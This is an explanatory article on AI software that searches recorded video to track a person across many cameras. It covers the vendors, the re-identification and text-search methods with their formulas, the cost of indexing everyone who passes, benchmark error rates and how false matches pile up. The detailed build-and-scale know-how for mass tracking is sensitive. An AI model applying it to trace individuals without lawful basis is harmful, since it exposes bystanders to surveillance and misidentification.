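# Searching recorded video to track a person across cameras: what it shows about AI-enabled mass surveillance, and which controls have been applied to it

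## What does it mean to track a person across recorded cameras?

Tracking a person across recorded cameras means using stored video from several cameras to work out where someone went. Police do it after a robbery or a disappearance. Railways, hotels and banks do it too, sometimes to find a thief or the owner of a suitcase. For most of the history of video surveillance, someone had to watch the recordings one camera at a time. Software can now catalogue the people who pass each camera, pick out those who resemble a chosen image or description, and show where and when they appeared. An operator can then piece together a route in minutes, even if nobody knows the person's name.

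### From playback to search

An organisation usually keeps its recordings in a video management system, the software that records, stores and plays back video from its cameras. *A Guide to Network Video Surveillance Systems for Security Professionals* (Ramirez and Harty, 2024) describes it as the hub through which operators watch live feeds, review old footage and adjust camera settings. Many of these systems can handle hundreds or even thousands of cameras, and they run on a server in the building, in the cloud, or on both.

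On its own, a system that records many cameras lets an operator pick a camera and a time and play the video. *Look Sharp*, an early Scientific American article on searchable surveillance video, identified this reliance on time stamps as the weak point of digital recording. Some systems could also filter by movement, but the Canadian camera maker Avigilon (2017) said when launching a rival method that searches had historically covered a single camera, by time, motion and activity. An operator could find every moment in a night when something moved at the north door, but had to look through the other cameras' recordings to learn which had also filmed the man who came through it.

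Recorded video becomes searchable once the system stores descriptions alongside it. Many newer cameras have processors that detect people and vehicles, note attributes such as the colour of clothing, and send these notes along as metadata. Ramirez and Harty give the example of an operator looking for a person in a red shirt and blue jeans, some time between 3:00 and 3:30 in the afternoon, who enters those details and has the footage in seconds. If the cameras lack such processors, a separate computer can analyse the video afterwards. Either way, the result is a searchable index in which each entry represents one sighting, meaning one person's pass through one camera's view. Searches are fast because the video has already been analysed.

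### The hours involved in watching by hand

*Usage de logiciels d'analyse vidéo par les services de la police* (Duthe, Girault and colleagues, 2024), a report by three inspectorates for the French interior ministry, gives examples from criminal investigations of the manual viewing that analysis software replaces. After Mohamed Merah's terrorist attacks in 2012, police seized 35 terabytes of video, about 10,000 hours, or nearly fourteen months of continuous playback at normal speed. One anti-terrorism investigator, with help from the national forensic service but no analysis software, took a year and a half to view it. Full-time work over that period is about 2,400 hours, so the investigator must have had substantial help or watched much of the video at higher speed.

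The amounts of video have grown since. After the riots of June 2023, the gendarmerie, France's second national police force, obtained 246 terabytes from a single town, about 26,000 hours of video that would take more than a thousand days to play continuously. A smaller case gives a better idea of the labour involved. When a girl named Lina disappeared in September 2023, investigators had more than 350 hours of video from 20 cameras. Three of them worked on it for three days, then one person worked on it for seven weeks, which comes to roughly an hour of work for every hour of video.

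Investigators collect these volumes partly because they cannot wait to find out which cameras matter. Every operator deletes its recordings after a set period, which was 72 hours at Toulouse's main station, so investigators tend to take everything near the scene at once and sort it later. The supply of video is also rising. Duthe and colleagues put the number of authorised cameras in places open to the public at more than 1.1 million, and together these produce several million hours of video a day.

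People are also poor at this kind of watching. The inspectors repeat a claim from a 2023 parliamentary report that an operator may miss up to 45 per cent of the activity on screen after 12 minutes of continuous viewing, and up to 95 per cent after 22 minutes. These figures are second-hand and very steep, so they are weak evidence for anything more exact than that attention fades. The inspectors themselves conclude that the police can no longer cope with the volume of video without software. However, they chose their examples because they were large, and they accept that in most cases an investigator can still review the video manually.

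### A red jacket leaves a station

An invented case helps to distinguish several terms that people often confuse. Someone steals a laptop at a railway station at 6:10 p.m. and leaves by the north exit in a red jacket. The station, a bus company and the town together have sixty cameras in the area, and a police officer has obtained all the recordings.

If the officer can only play back recordings, they start with the camera at the north exit, see which way the person in the jacket turns, open the footage from the next camera along that street, and repeat. They can lose an hour by guessing wrong at one junction.

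Appearance search means searching recorded video for people who look like a chosen image or fit a description, using clothing, body shape and sometimes the face. The officer clicks on the thief in the first recording, and the software returns possible sightings from the other cameras, ranked by similarity to the chosen image. If the station camera was broken and the officer has only a witness's account, the officer can search instead for someone in a red jacket with a rucksack, heading north. The results will include other people in red jackets. The officer removes them and sorts the rest by time to get a route: the exit at 18:10, a bus stop at 18:16 and a shopping street at 18:41.

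Tracking a person across recorded cameras relies on a computing task that researchers call re-identification, which means deciding whether two images from different cameras show the same person. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) describes a network of cameras whose views do not overlap, so a person leaves one view and appears in another at a different angle, in different light and perhaps in a blurrier picture. In the formal version in *Evolution of ReID* (2025), the software compares one query image with a gallery of stored images and picks the one with the smallest measured difference. It does this without using names. IARPA's *LINCing People, Vehicles, and Objects in Time and Place* (2024), which announced a research programme for the US intelligence agencies, set the goal of linking people across unrelated cameras with no prior set of known people to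 match them against.

The officer has a route but still does not know whose it is. Face recognition can identify the person. It matches a face against stored faces, usually to learn or confirm who someone is. British police use a version called retrospective facial recognition. According to the government factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), officers take an image from a security camera, phone or video doorbell, compare it with photographs taken on arrest, and have a trained operator check the possible matches. The Police National Database, where most of these searches run, holds more than 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science research office.

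The British term "retrospective facial recognition" is easily confused with retrospective search in the broader sense. The first compares a picture from a recording with a collection of police photographs, while the second searches the stored recordings themselves. In the laptop case, the face search provides a name and the search of the recordings provides a route. The two can easily be combined, because once a face match or a bank card used at a shop till links a name to any one sighting, the whole route is linked to that name.

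The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2025), a consultation on new rules for the police, gives an example close to the red-jacket case: police search hundreds of hours of high-street footage for the route of a wanted person in a particular style and colour of jacket. The Home Office lists this as "object recognition", separately from biometric technologies such as face recognition. In practice the two can overlap, since an appearance search may also use the face. Security World Market's *Avigilon extends video analytics capabilities* reports that Avigilon added faces to its product so that it could find the same person even after a change of clothes. If the thief takes off the red jacket on the bus, a search by clothing will probably stop finding them, while a search that includes the face may find them again, though it still won't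 produce a name.

In live monitoring, a guard or a program watches a camera feed as it arrives. Live facial recognition software compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find. According to the Home Office, it deletes the image at once if there is no match. Police have to choose the people on a watchlist beforehand, but with recordings they can decide afterwards to search for anyone who walked past a camera during the retention period.

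Searching recorded video can be close to monitoring it live, since a recording may be only minutes old when someone searches it. Vendors sell both functions. According to Duthe and colleagues, BriefCam, an Israeli company whose software is used in many countries, offers one product that searches recordings and another that adds real-time alerts.

### How the products developed

One of the early sellers was 3VR, a San Francisco company. Its software gave a numeric value to every face, licence plate or other object that entered the frame and saved the values for later comparison. Scientific American described how Union Savings Bank used it in all 18 of its Connecticut branches. A fraud investigator there could type in the number of a suspicious transaction and see pictures of the person at the teller's window. The investigator could then use one of those pictures to search other branches' recordings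 from recent weeks or months for the same person, which is most of what an appearance search does, though within one company's premises.

BriefCam's video synopsis software lets a viewer see within a few minutes all the moving people and vehicles that passed a camera at different times, each with a time stamp that links to the original footage. BriefCam says that Shmuel Peleg, Gideon Ben-Zvi and Yaron Caspi founded the company in 2007, based on work at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The university's project page, *Video Synopsis and Indexing*, lists papers from 2006 onwards. Investigators used the software after Anders Breivik's attack in Norway in 2011 and the Boston bombing in 2013. It came to include searches by clothing colour, bags, headgear and direction of movement, and face recognition from November 2018. Canon has owned the company since 2018.

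Other firms sold the search for one person as a product in itself. NICE's *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2014) announced Suspect Search, in which the operator starts from a recorded image, an uploaded full-body photograph or a composite. NICE said that its software filtered out 95 per cent of irrelevant images, cutting the review of an hour of video to less than a minute, but the system was then running only in trial projects. Avigilon followed in February 2017 with Appearance Search, which was built into its video management system and covered all the cameras on a site. The product profile *Avigilon Appearance Search Technology* describes a later version that let users start without an image, by selecting hair colour, clothing colour, gender and age.

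A public laboratory provides a somewhat better indication of the time saved, though this too relies on the developers' own account. MIT Lincoln Laboratory built a tool for the US Department of Homeland Security that follows a person from camera to camera and assembles the clips into one video. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Industry partnership expands applications for MIT-LL’s video surveillance analytics technology* (2021) reported that, after trials in two mass transit facilities, investigations that usually took days took hours, and review tasks went from hours to minutes.

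In the 2020s, typed descriptions began to replace the menus. *Action-Aligned Retrieval with Pairwise Multimodal Reranking for Text-Based Person Anomaly Search* (2026) defines the task as ranking a gallery of pedestrian images by how well they match a sentence about what someone looks like and is doing. Installed systems lag behind this research. In *Technology Enhances Forensic Search* (Scally, 2025), a manager at the camera maker Hanwha doubted that typing a keyword and instantly searching every camera was practical on many systems. Both the camera and the management software have to support the feature, and few organisations replace all their cameras at once.

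All these newer tools depend on AI, and some, including BriefCam, work on footage from existing cameras, so a town can become much easier to search without adding cameras. The labour of watching footage used to limit how often anyone traced a stranger's movements. A general question about AI-enabled surveillance is what happens when most of that labour disappears. A more practical question is which limits on these searches have worked. Courts, regulators, legislators, cities, police forces and vendors have all tried to set limits, and some have been in place long enough to ask.

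## How does the software find one person across many cameras?

The software does most of the processing before anyone searches. It finds the people in each recording, reduces each person's pass through a camera's view to some labels and a list of numbers, and stores these in the index. When the officer in the laptop case clicks on the thief at the north exit, the software compares the list for that pass with the others in the index and shows the closest matches.

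### From frames to sightings

In the first step, detection, a neural network goes through the video frames and draws a box around each person it finds. According to BriefCam's user guide (2025), the box must be at least 32 by 12 pixels for the software to recognise that something is a person, and at least 64 by 32 for it to tell a man from a woman or describe clothes. The software may therefore index someone at the far end of a platform only as a person, with no sex or clothing recorded. Duthe and colleagues note that a camera's own motion also interferes with BriefCam's detection of moving objects, and that French towns increasingly choose cameras that turn or move for their streets.

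A person who takes eight seconds to cross the view appears in 200 frames of a video shot at 25 frames a second. The software has to join the 200 boxes marking that person into one sighting. It uses each box's position and speed to predict where it should be in the next frame, then checks which new box fits. *Multi Camera Connected Vision System with Multi View Analytics* (2025), a survey of the field, lists the Kalman filter among the tools for this. The filter predicts an object's next position and corrects the estimate with each new observation.

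Many systems track people within each camera first and link the cameras afterwards. Mistakes made in a single camera's footage then carry over into the linking, as *Online Multi-Camera 3D Tracking via ID Prediction over Recurrent Sparse Queries* (2026) points out. If the thief walks behind a pillar, the software may record two sightings instead of one. If two people cross paths, it may swap them, so that one sighting contains pictures of both.

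The software also labels each sighting. BriefCam's labels describe the person as a man, woman or child and record sleeve length, the colours of upper and lower clothing, hats, face masks, bags, direction, speed and time in view. A hood counts as a hat, and a search for hand-held bags may bring up someone carrying a laptop.

### How a picture becomes a list of numbers

Two men in red jackets can get the same labels, so the software tells them apart with an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the image so that people who look alike get similar lists. Engineers used to design such descriptions by hand. The survey *Multi Camera Connected Vision System with Multi View Analytics* reports that embeddings learned from examples worked better than hand-designed descriptions when light and pose changed.

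A person can't read any meaning from the individual numbers. The software treats each list as an arrow and compares two lists by the angle between their arrows. The usual measure is cosine similarity. To calculate it, the software multiplies the lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the lengths of both arrows.

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the thief at the north exit had the embedding (0.6, 0.8). A sighting at the bus stop with (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Another with (0.8, −0.6) would score 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. These examples need no division because all the arrows have length 1. Software usually scales its embeddings to length 1 in advance to avoid the division, so each comparison takes one multiplication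 per number in the list.

Training determines which differences between pictures count. A common method gives the network three images at a time: an anchor *a*, a second image *p* of the same person, preferably from another camera, and an image *n* of somebody else. The triplet loss measures how badly the network has placed them:

L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

Here d is the distance between two embeddings, for instance 1 minus their cosine similarity, and m is a margin that the developers choose. The loss is zero when the stranger's image is at least m farther from the anchor than the same person's second image is. With a margin of 0.3, if the two images of one person are 0.4 apart and the stranger is 0.5 away, the stranger is correctly farther away, but the gap of 0.1 is smaller than the margin, so the loss is 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.2. Training then adjusts the network to pull the matching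 pair together and push the stranger away. After many triplets, the embedding depends less on angle, light and background, which change from camera to camera, and more on what stays the same.

The features that stay the same across images of one person usually include their clothes, because most collections of training images show each person on a single occasion. BriefCam says its appearance search finds people who a human operator would think look similar, mostly when they wear the same clothes throughout. For a distant or blurred figure, the software uses cruder traits, such as size, colour, speed and direction.

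### Searching with words

When an officer has a witness's description, such as "man with red backpack," but no image, the software has to turn the description into a list of numbers that it can compare with lists made from pictures.

Developers do this by training two networks together, one for images and one for text, whose outputs have the same length and lie in a shared space. *ROGLE* (Jia, Xie and colleagues, 2026) starts, as many others do, from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on 400 million images with captions. The image network cuts a picture into patches, processes them together and condenses them into one embedding. The text network splits the sentence into word fragments and condenses them in much the same way.

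The two networks then train on images with matching descriptions. In a batch of N pairs, each image should be more similar to its own text than to the other N − 1 texts. Jia and colleagues use this loss to match parts of an image with single sentences:

L = −(1/N) Σₙ log [ exp(cos(vₙ, tₙ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(vₙ, tₖ)/τ) ]

In the formula, vₙ is the embedding of an image part, tₙ is the embedding of its sentence, and τ sets how much small differences in similarity affect the result. The fraction works as the probability the network assigns to the right sentence. Jia and colleagues set τ at 0.02. If there are only two sentences, with similarities of 0.30 for the right one and 0.26 for the wrong one, the difference of 0.04 divided by 0.02 is 2, so the probability is e²/(e² + 1), or about 88 per cent. Training pushes this probability towards 100 per cent. A related loss does the same for whole images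 and whole captions.

Jia and colleagues added part matching because CLIP learned from short, general captions, so models built on it capture a person's overall look but tend to miss details such as shoes or hairstyle. They cut each image into two to five regions, split a long caption into sentences, and had CLIP pick the sentence that best fits each region, so nobody had to label the regions by hand. Training took eight to ten hours per dataset on a single gaming graphics card, so small firms could do this kind of work.

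Embeddings can be added and subtracted in ways that roughly match their meanings. In an example from Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), subtracting the embedding of "black" from that of an image of a black coat, then adding that of "red", gives a result close to the embedding of an image of a red coat. Their paper, *Towards Robust Text-to-Image Person Retrieval*, mainly addresses the problem that two sentences with the same meaning can have different embeddings, so "a man wearing a blue jacket" and "a man with a blue jacket" may return different people. They had language models reword each query several times and added the average embedding of the rewordings to the original one. They also enriched the image embeddings with machine-written descriptions. Together, these steps raised the share of searches that ranked the right person first by between a quarter of a percentage point and three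 points, depending on the system and the dataset. An operator would probably benefit from trying more than one phrasing.

Descriptions for training text-based person search used to be scarce. CUHK-PEDES, the first dataset for the task, has about 80,000. In *Generative Retrieval for Unsupervised Text-Based Person Search*, Ye, Ji and colleagues (2026) produced 3.6 million without a human annotator. They used an AI model that handles both images and text to generate and answer questions about each picture, compare the person with a similar-looking one, and rewrite the result in several styles.

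Products now use this method. Axis (2026), a Swedish camera maker, bases the free-text search in its video management system on an open-source model that it adapted to security video. Axis explains that the results appear as thumbnails, most relevant first, with the camera's name, the time and the date. The chip maker NVIDIA offers developers a toolkit for plain-language searches of stored video for actions, events and attributes. A developer's post, *Video Analytics AI Agents at GTC 2026* (2026), reports that the toolkit can now compute an embedding for each detected object and use an AI agent to review the results.

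Free-text search lets operators look for traits that are not on a vendor's menu. In the BriefCam edition that the French police bought, users could search only by criteria on the vendor's list, according to Duthe and colleagues. BriefCam suggests that users looking for a person with pink hair choose pink as the colour of the upper clothing and reduce the area that has to match. With text embeddings, the operator can type "pink hair" even if nobody anticipated that search when the software indexed the video. Leaving a trait off a menu therefore no longer keeps it out of searches, and a vendor that wants to exclude it has to screen the words of the query, as Axis does with offensive terms.

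### From a ranked list to a route

The operator gets a ranked list of sightings whether they search with a picture or a sentence, and BriefCam lets them choose how strict the search should be. A stricter search returns fewer false matches but misses more sightings of the person they are looking for. False matches also increase with the number of sightings searched.

The operator confirms some results and uses them to search again. If the first picture shows the thief from behind, searching with a confirmed picture from the front may find sightings that the first search missed. BriefCam accepts several pictures in one appearance search. Intel's face-search program, documented in *How to Use the POI Re-identification System*, lets users register a person with up to five images. Software can combine several pictures by averaging their embeddings, or by comparing each sighting with every picture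 and keeping the best score.

Time and place help to narrow the list. Suppose the bus stop is 600 metres from the north exit, which the thief left at 18:10. A sighting of a red jacket at the bus stop at 18:16 fits a brisk walk. One at 18:11 would require a speed of ten metres a second, and the software can drop it however similar it looks. In general, if a confirmed sighting took place at time t₁ and a candidate at a later time t₂, with a distance D between the cameras, the candidate survives only if

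t₂ − t₁ ≥ D / v

where v is the highest plausible speed. The choice of v matters, since a limit for walkers would wrongly exclude a thief who jumped into a taxi. An upper limit on the time is weaker evidence, because the thief may have stopped for coffee.

Some research systems apply rules about location before or alongside the comparison of appearances. *Refer-CityFlow and M3Track* (2026) presents software that follows targets across cameras from a typed query. It first discards pairs of sightings that the camera layout makes impossible, then computes cosine distances only for the rest. The system in *Online 3D Multi-Camera Perception through Robust 2D Tracking and Depth-based Late Aggregation* (2025) does not treat two figures as the same person if they are too far apart on a common map at the same moment or appear together in one camera's view. These checks work best where cameras overlap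 or where someone has measured their positions. Elsewhere, *Beyond the Survey* (2026) explains, linking relies heavily on re-identification.

BriefCam has a simpler version, Fast Track. The operator selects a person, sets a distance from the camera and a span of time, 30 minutes by default, and searches the surrounding cameras. Fast Track doesn't calculate travel times, but these limits can remove most of the candidates. A camera with 2,000 sightings a day has about 42 in an average half-hour, so twenty such cameras nearby have roughly 830. According to BriefCam, Fast Track works with only two makes of video management system, and only if someone has entered the cameras' locations.

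Once the operator has the right sightings, putting them in order is easy. Intel's program returns a chronological list of the cameras and areas a person visited, with pictures of each entry and exit and the time spent in each zone. Scally shows a similar timeline from Kastle, an American building-security company. In another Kastle example, the user enters a person's name to search a month of recordings from some three dozen cameras. This is possible only if the system already connects names with appearances. Such timelines still have gaps. One may place the thief at the exit at 18:10 and at the bus stop at 18:16, but the operator has to guess what happened in between.

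Software can also link people whom nobody has asked about. *Refer-CityFlow and M3Track* describes a system that groups similar tracks from different cameras, gives each group an identity number, and attaches new tracks to earlier ones that dropped out of view. The system then keeps the trajectories that passed a chosen camera within a chosen period, so the query selects from routes the software has already assembled.

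### How big the index is, and what a search costs

Suppose a city has 1,000 cameras, each camera records 2,000 sightings a day, and the city keeps the index for 30 days. That makes

1,000 × 2,000 × 30 = 60 million entries.

An embedding of 512 numbers at 2 bytes each takes up 1,024 bytes, so 60 million embeddings take up about 61 gigabytes. Comparing one query with all of them takes 60 million × 512, or about 31 billion, multiplications. A single server can hold all the embeddings in memory, and if it reads 200 gigabytes a second, it can read them all in about a third of a second. Specialised search libraries can shorten this further by skipping the less promising embeddings.

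The recordings take up about 40,000 times as much space as the embeddings. A thousand cameras produce 720,000 hours of video in 30 days, or 2.5 million gigabytes at 3.5 gigabytes an hour, the rate of the recordings in the Merah case. A full year of embeddings would take only about 750 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive, though adding thumbnails would make the index considerably larger. Storage costs therefore give an operator a reason to delete old video but hardly any reason to delete the embeddings.

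Building the index takes far more computing than searching it. If the software examines ten frames a second from each camera, the city's cameras yield about 26 billion frames in 30 days. A small detection network needs roughly ten billion multiplications for each frame. By that estimate, searching the whole month takes about as much computing as finding the people in three frames. Producing the embeddings takes much less computing than detection. The model that Jia and colleagues built handles 128 pairs of images and texts a second on one graphics card, and the city's two million daily sightings average 23 a second.

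An operator who wants quick answers therefore pays to index everyone who passes, after which each search costs almost nothing. The software can't index only suspects, because nobody knows yet who they will be. Intel's program has one index of registered people and another of all detections, and it searches the second when the person is not in the first. Once the index of all detections exists, operators no longer have to limit searches to serious cases to save money.

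Real products have other bottlenecks. BriefCam advises users to put no more than 200 video sources in one case, since each source adds to the load on the filters. Organisations also differ in when they index. The French national forces load recordings into BriefCam after obtaining them for a particular investigation. Duthe and colleagues say that the software needs a dedicated computer with powerful graphics processors and that the initial processing can take significant time. An investigator therefore has to decide that a case is worth the wait. BriefCam can also process chosen cameras on a daily or weekly schedule, so the index can be ready before an investigation begins.

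### What BriefCam's editions do

BriefCam combines most of these steps with a condensed playback called video synopsis. The synopsis needs no query, so it suits an investigator who doesn't yet know whom to look for. The software cuts each moving person or vehicle out of the footage and lays the cut-outs over the original scene. People who crossed a courtyard at nine, eleven and half past three appear to cross it together. A slider sets how many appear at once, and showing more makes the clip shorter.

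BriefCam's Review edition searches recordings, and its Respond edition adds live alerts. Duthe and colleagues also describe a third edition, Research, which produces statistics and dashboards and can retrace a selected person's route within a given area. The French police and gendarmerie bought only Review.

BriefCam's later guide divides the functions differently. Search across several cameras, appearance similarity, face recognition and Fast Track all belong to Review, so an investigator with that edition alone can piece together a route by hand. Research follows people from camera to camera by their faces, provided that every camera gets a good picture. BriefCam presents this mainly as a way to count how many different visitors came, how long they stayed and how many returned. Research stores the faces as lists of numbers without names and by default looks back 30 days to tell new visitors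 from returning ones. It can also count people by the route they took. One sample formula counts the people on watchlists who passed the cameras "Left Wing" and "Exit 1" but not "Entrance 2".

Milestone, which owns BriefCam, now sells the three editions as modules in four packages, and its *Video analytics software* lists Review in all four. A rule that only barred police from buying Research would not stop them from retracing someone's route with Review.

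## How often does it pick the wrong person?

On the best-known test, current software ranks the right person first in about 96 of every 100 searches. On footage from cameras it was not trained on, that can fall to about 50. The number of strangers among the results also depends on how many sightings the software has to search, so an investigator can't work it out from these figures alone.

### What the usual scores measure

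In a re-identification test, the software ranks a gallery of pictures by their similarity to a query picture. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of queries for which the first result shows the right person. The other usual score, mean average precision or mAP, takes account of every correct picture in the gallery. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Person Re-ID in 2025*, gives the formula. For a query with K correct pictures, the average precision is

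AP = (1/K) × the sum of P(k) over every rank k that holds a correct picture

where P(k) is the share of the first k results that are correct. The mAP is the mean of AP over all queries.

Suppose the laptop thief passed four other cameras, and the software ranks those sightings 1st, 2nd, 10th and 40th. The precision at those ranks is 1/1, 2/2, 3/10 and 4/40, so the average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.3 + 0.1)/4 = 0.6. The search is a success under rank-1 accuracy because the top result is correct, but the officer, who wants the whole route, has to look through 36 images of other people to find all four sightings.

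An mAP of 60 per cent is also hard to interpret in practice. It might mean that most searches go moderately well, or that some go perfectly and others fail. Both scores also assume that the person is in the gallery. The officer often doesn't know whether the thief passed the bus stop, and the software will rank somebody first even if the thief didn't.

### Market-1501 and the Duke campus

Market-1501 has been the standard test for most of the past decade. It holds 32,668 images of 1,501 people from six cameras outside a supermarket near Tsinghua University in China, according to *Person Re-Identification System at Semantic Level based on Pedestrian Attributes Ontology* (2025). When Liang Zheng and colleagues released it in 2015, their own method had a rank-1 accuracy of about 44 per cent. By 2019, a fairly ordinary but carefully trained network reached 94.5 per cent, with an mAP of 85.9 per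 cent. *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) reports a rank-1 accuracy of 96.5 per cent and an mAP of 92.5 per cent, so there is little left to gain on this test.

Some of the gains that researchers report come from the rules of the test. The test leaves out pictures of the wanted person taken by the same camera as the query picture, but keeps that camera's pictures of everyone else. A program can therefore improve its score by moving everything from that camera down the list, without recognising anybody better. *Separating Protocol Effects from Spatio-Temporal Evidence in Person Re-Identification Re-Ranking* (Fauzan, Doan and colleagues, 2026) examined a program that was meant to have learned from camera positions and times. The program added 2.3 points of mAP, but moving the same camera's pictures down the list added 2.2 points by itself.

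DukeMTMC, the other early standard, came from eight cameras that researchers set up on the Duke University campus in 2014. The version for re-identification has 36,411 images of 1,404 people. Duke withdrew the data in June 2019, after finding that the team had filmed outdoors and let anyone download the data, neither of which its ethics board had approved. Other people already had copies, and some researchers still use the dataset. *AIDA-ReID* (2026) says it uses DukeMTMC strictly for academic research. *Intra-Class Diversity Loss for Person Re-Identification* (2026) lists it among three widely used datasets without such a statement.

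### New cameras, poor pictures and different clothes

A town that buys the software will have different cameras, streets and light from those in the training images. *DiffReID* (2026) shows how much this can reduce accuracy. The test set was MSMT17, which has 126,441 images of 4,101 people, taken by 15 indoor and outdoor cameras at different times and in different weather. A model trained on images from those cameras had a rank-1 accuracy of 91.2 per cent and an mAP of 79.0. The same kind of model trained on Market-1501 had a rank-1 accuracy of 51.5 per cent and an mAP of 24.6.

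Researchers have had some success in improving accuracy on unfamiliar cameras. *Multi-Grained Vision-Language Alignment for Domain Generalized Person Re-Identification* (2026) compares methods trained on Market-1501 and tested on MSMT17. A 2020 method had an mAP of 7.0 per cent, and the paper's own method reached 27.6 per cent. Training on three datasets instead of one raised that to 34.5 per cent, still less than half of what DiffReID achieved on familiar cameras.

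Software can also adapt to a new site by learning from its footage, without anyone labelling the people in it. How well this works depends heavily on the site. Among the methods compared in *MDA framework* (2026), the best mAP after adaptation was 82.7 per cent on Market-1501 but only 32.1 per cent on MSMT17, so a buyer would learn more from a trial on local recordings than from any published score.

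Balasubramanian ran 11 models on nine datasets. One of them, CLIP-ReID, had learned from MSMT17, and its results varied enormously:

| Test images | mAP |
|---|---|
| MSMT17, the cameras used in training | 66.2% |
| DukeMTMC, a university campus | 58.3% |
| Market-1501, outside a supermarket | 50.6% |
| GRID, a dim underground station at low resolution | 38.6% |
| IUSReID, people partly out of sight, harsh changes of light, odd angles | 13.9% |
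| CelebReID, press and street photographs of celebrities | 7.9% |

The datasets differ in size and in how many correct pictures each query has, so small differences between rows mean little, but the fall to 13.9 per cent is too large to dismiss on those grounds. Of these datasets, IUSReID is the closest to a packed platform. It mixes several difficulties, though, so the score does not show how much of the loss comes from people standing in front of one another.

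Low resolution also makes searches that start from a description less accurate. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Resolution Semantic Transfer for Robust Text-to-Image Retrieval in Low-Resolution Surveillance*, degraded the images in the text-search dataset CUHK-PEDES. An existing model put the right person first in 67.1 per cent of searches when the gallery mixed sharp and blurred images, and in 54.8 per cent when all the images had very low resolution. Training on matched pairs of sharp and blurred images raised another existing model's score at very low resolution from 54.5 to 56.9 per cent. Their new method, which adds further steps to this training, reached 61.8 per cent. Ji, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STaG*, warn of a "catastrophic drop" in accuracy for text searches on new cameras.

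*Thinking Before Matching* says it is highly challenging to find people who have changed their clothes. Its method ranked the right person first in 90.2 per cent of searches on VC-Clothes, a dataset of people in different outfits, but those images come from a video game.

Investigators also face problems that don't show up in a benchmark, where someone has already cut out each person and put the pictures in order. Duthe and colleagues found that French users rated BriefCam highly but had to work around its limits. It had trouble with moving cameras, was slow to process video at first, couldn't read manufacturers' own video formats until someone converted the files, and limited how much video a user could load. Any such software is also less effective on night recordings. Most of these problems cause missed sightings rather than false matches, but missed sightings can also mislead. An officer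 who gets no result from the bus stop may conclude that the thief never went there.

### Two American research programmes

Video LINCS, the IARPA programme for linking people across unrelated cameras, provides a test closer to real use. *TransFIRA+* (Tu, Narayan and colleagues, 2026) used two of its datasets, made with actors who had signed consent forms. The software had to process uncut security video, and any failure to detect a person counted against it. Neither dataset was used to train the body-recognition model.

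In the first test, six cameras filmed 26 people indoors and in a courtyard. The top result was the right person in 79.7 per cent of searches, and the mAP was 63.0 per cent. In the second, eleven cameras covered roads, car parks, entrances and stairwells, and people appeared less than half as tall in the picture as in the first. The top result was right in 60.8 per cent of searches, and the mAP was 26.4 per cent. The software therefore put a wrong person first in about four out of ten searches, even though the second test included only 66 people, far fewer than a station has in a minute.

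About a fifth of the correct matches received no score, mostly because the software failed to extract anything usable from one of the sightings. Adding face recognition to body recognition hardly helped. At the second site, where half of the faces were under 17 pixels high, it raised the mean average precision (mAP) by a tenth of a point.

IARPA's BRIAR programme deals with people much farther away. It aims to recognise them from 300 metres or more, through turbulent air, or from towers and aircraft, according to *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025). *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) tested FarSight, a system that combines face, body shape and gait, on video of 424 people. In clips without usable faces, it put the right person among the first 20 results in 91.0 per cent of searches, up from 62.0 per cent for the previous version. Gait alone reached 90.6 per cent.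 A new jacket does little to change how someone walks, so gait recognition may eventually weaken the protection that a change of clothes gives.

That result came from a closed search, in which the right person was always in the gallery. An investigator who doesn't know whether the suspect is on the recordings needs an open search, in which the software also has to return no match when the person is absent. The researchers set FarSight strictly enough that only 1 per cent of searches for absent people produced a result. It then missed 69.3 per cent of the people who were present, or 44.9 per cent when their faces were visible.

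### Sixteen right results among a hundred wrong ones

Even a very low error rate produces many false matches in a large index. Suppose an index holds 1 million sightings and 20 of them show the thief. The software finds 80 per cent of those 20 and wrongly returns 1 in 10,000 of the rest. It gives

20 × 0.8 = 16 right results and 999,980 × 0.0001 ≈ 100 wrong ones.

The software classified 99.99 per cent of the sightings correctly, but only 16 of the 116 results, or 14 per cent, show the thief, so any single result probably shows a stranger.

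If the officer searches only the cameras near the station, for the half hour after the theft, there are 5,000 sightings to search, five of which show the thief. With the same error rates, the software returns four right results and on average half a wrong one, so 89 per cent of the results are right. The share is higher than before only because the officer searched 995,000 fewer sightings. Searching the month-long city index of 60 million sightings from the previous section would return about 6,000 wrong results.

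The assumed 80 per cent is high for difficult footage. Tu and colleagues tested a body-recognition model on BRIAR video with the false match rate fixed at the same 1 in 10,000. It accepted between 33 and 37 per cent of the true pairs, depending on how they combined the frames. At 37 per cent, the million-sighting search would return about seven correct results and 100 wrong ones. At a stricter setting of one false match in a million, the model accepted at most 11 per cent of true pairs, so the search would return two of the thief's 20 sightings and one of a stranger.

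Benchmarks understate this problem because matches are more common in them than in the example. In the Market-1501 training images, Fauzan and colleagues counted 114,025 matching pairs among 68 million pairs from different cameras, or about one in 600. In the example, one sighting in 50,000 shows the thief.

The benefit of using time and place also depends on the setting. When Fauzan and colleagues added a better-designed measure of camera and time to a strong model, it corrected the first result for 4.2 per cent of queries and made it wrong for 0.1 per cent. The gain was modest, but the six cameras all stood outside one supermarket. Across a city, timing can rule out almost everyone, but not people who resemble the thief because of where they are, such as football supporters in the same red shirts leaving the same match. The 1 in 10,000 figure is an average, and false matches will be far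 more common in a crowd like that.

### How one mistake spreads along a route

An operator who follows a person from camera to camera uses each confirmed sighting to search for the next. Suppose the operator mistakes another man in a red jacket for the thief at the bus stop. The next search starts from that man's picture and the place and time he was seen. If the software works well, it will now follow the wrong man onto the bus and then to the shopping street. The later sightings match one another and the times fit, so the route looks convincing.

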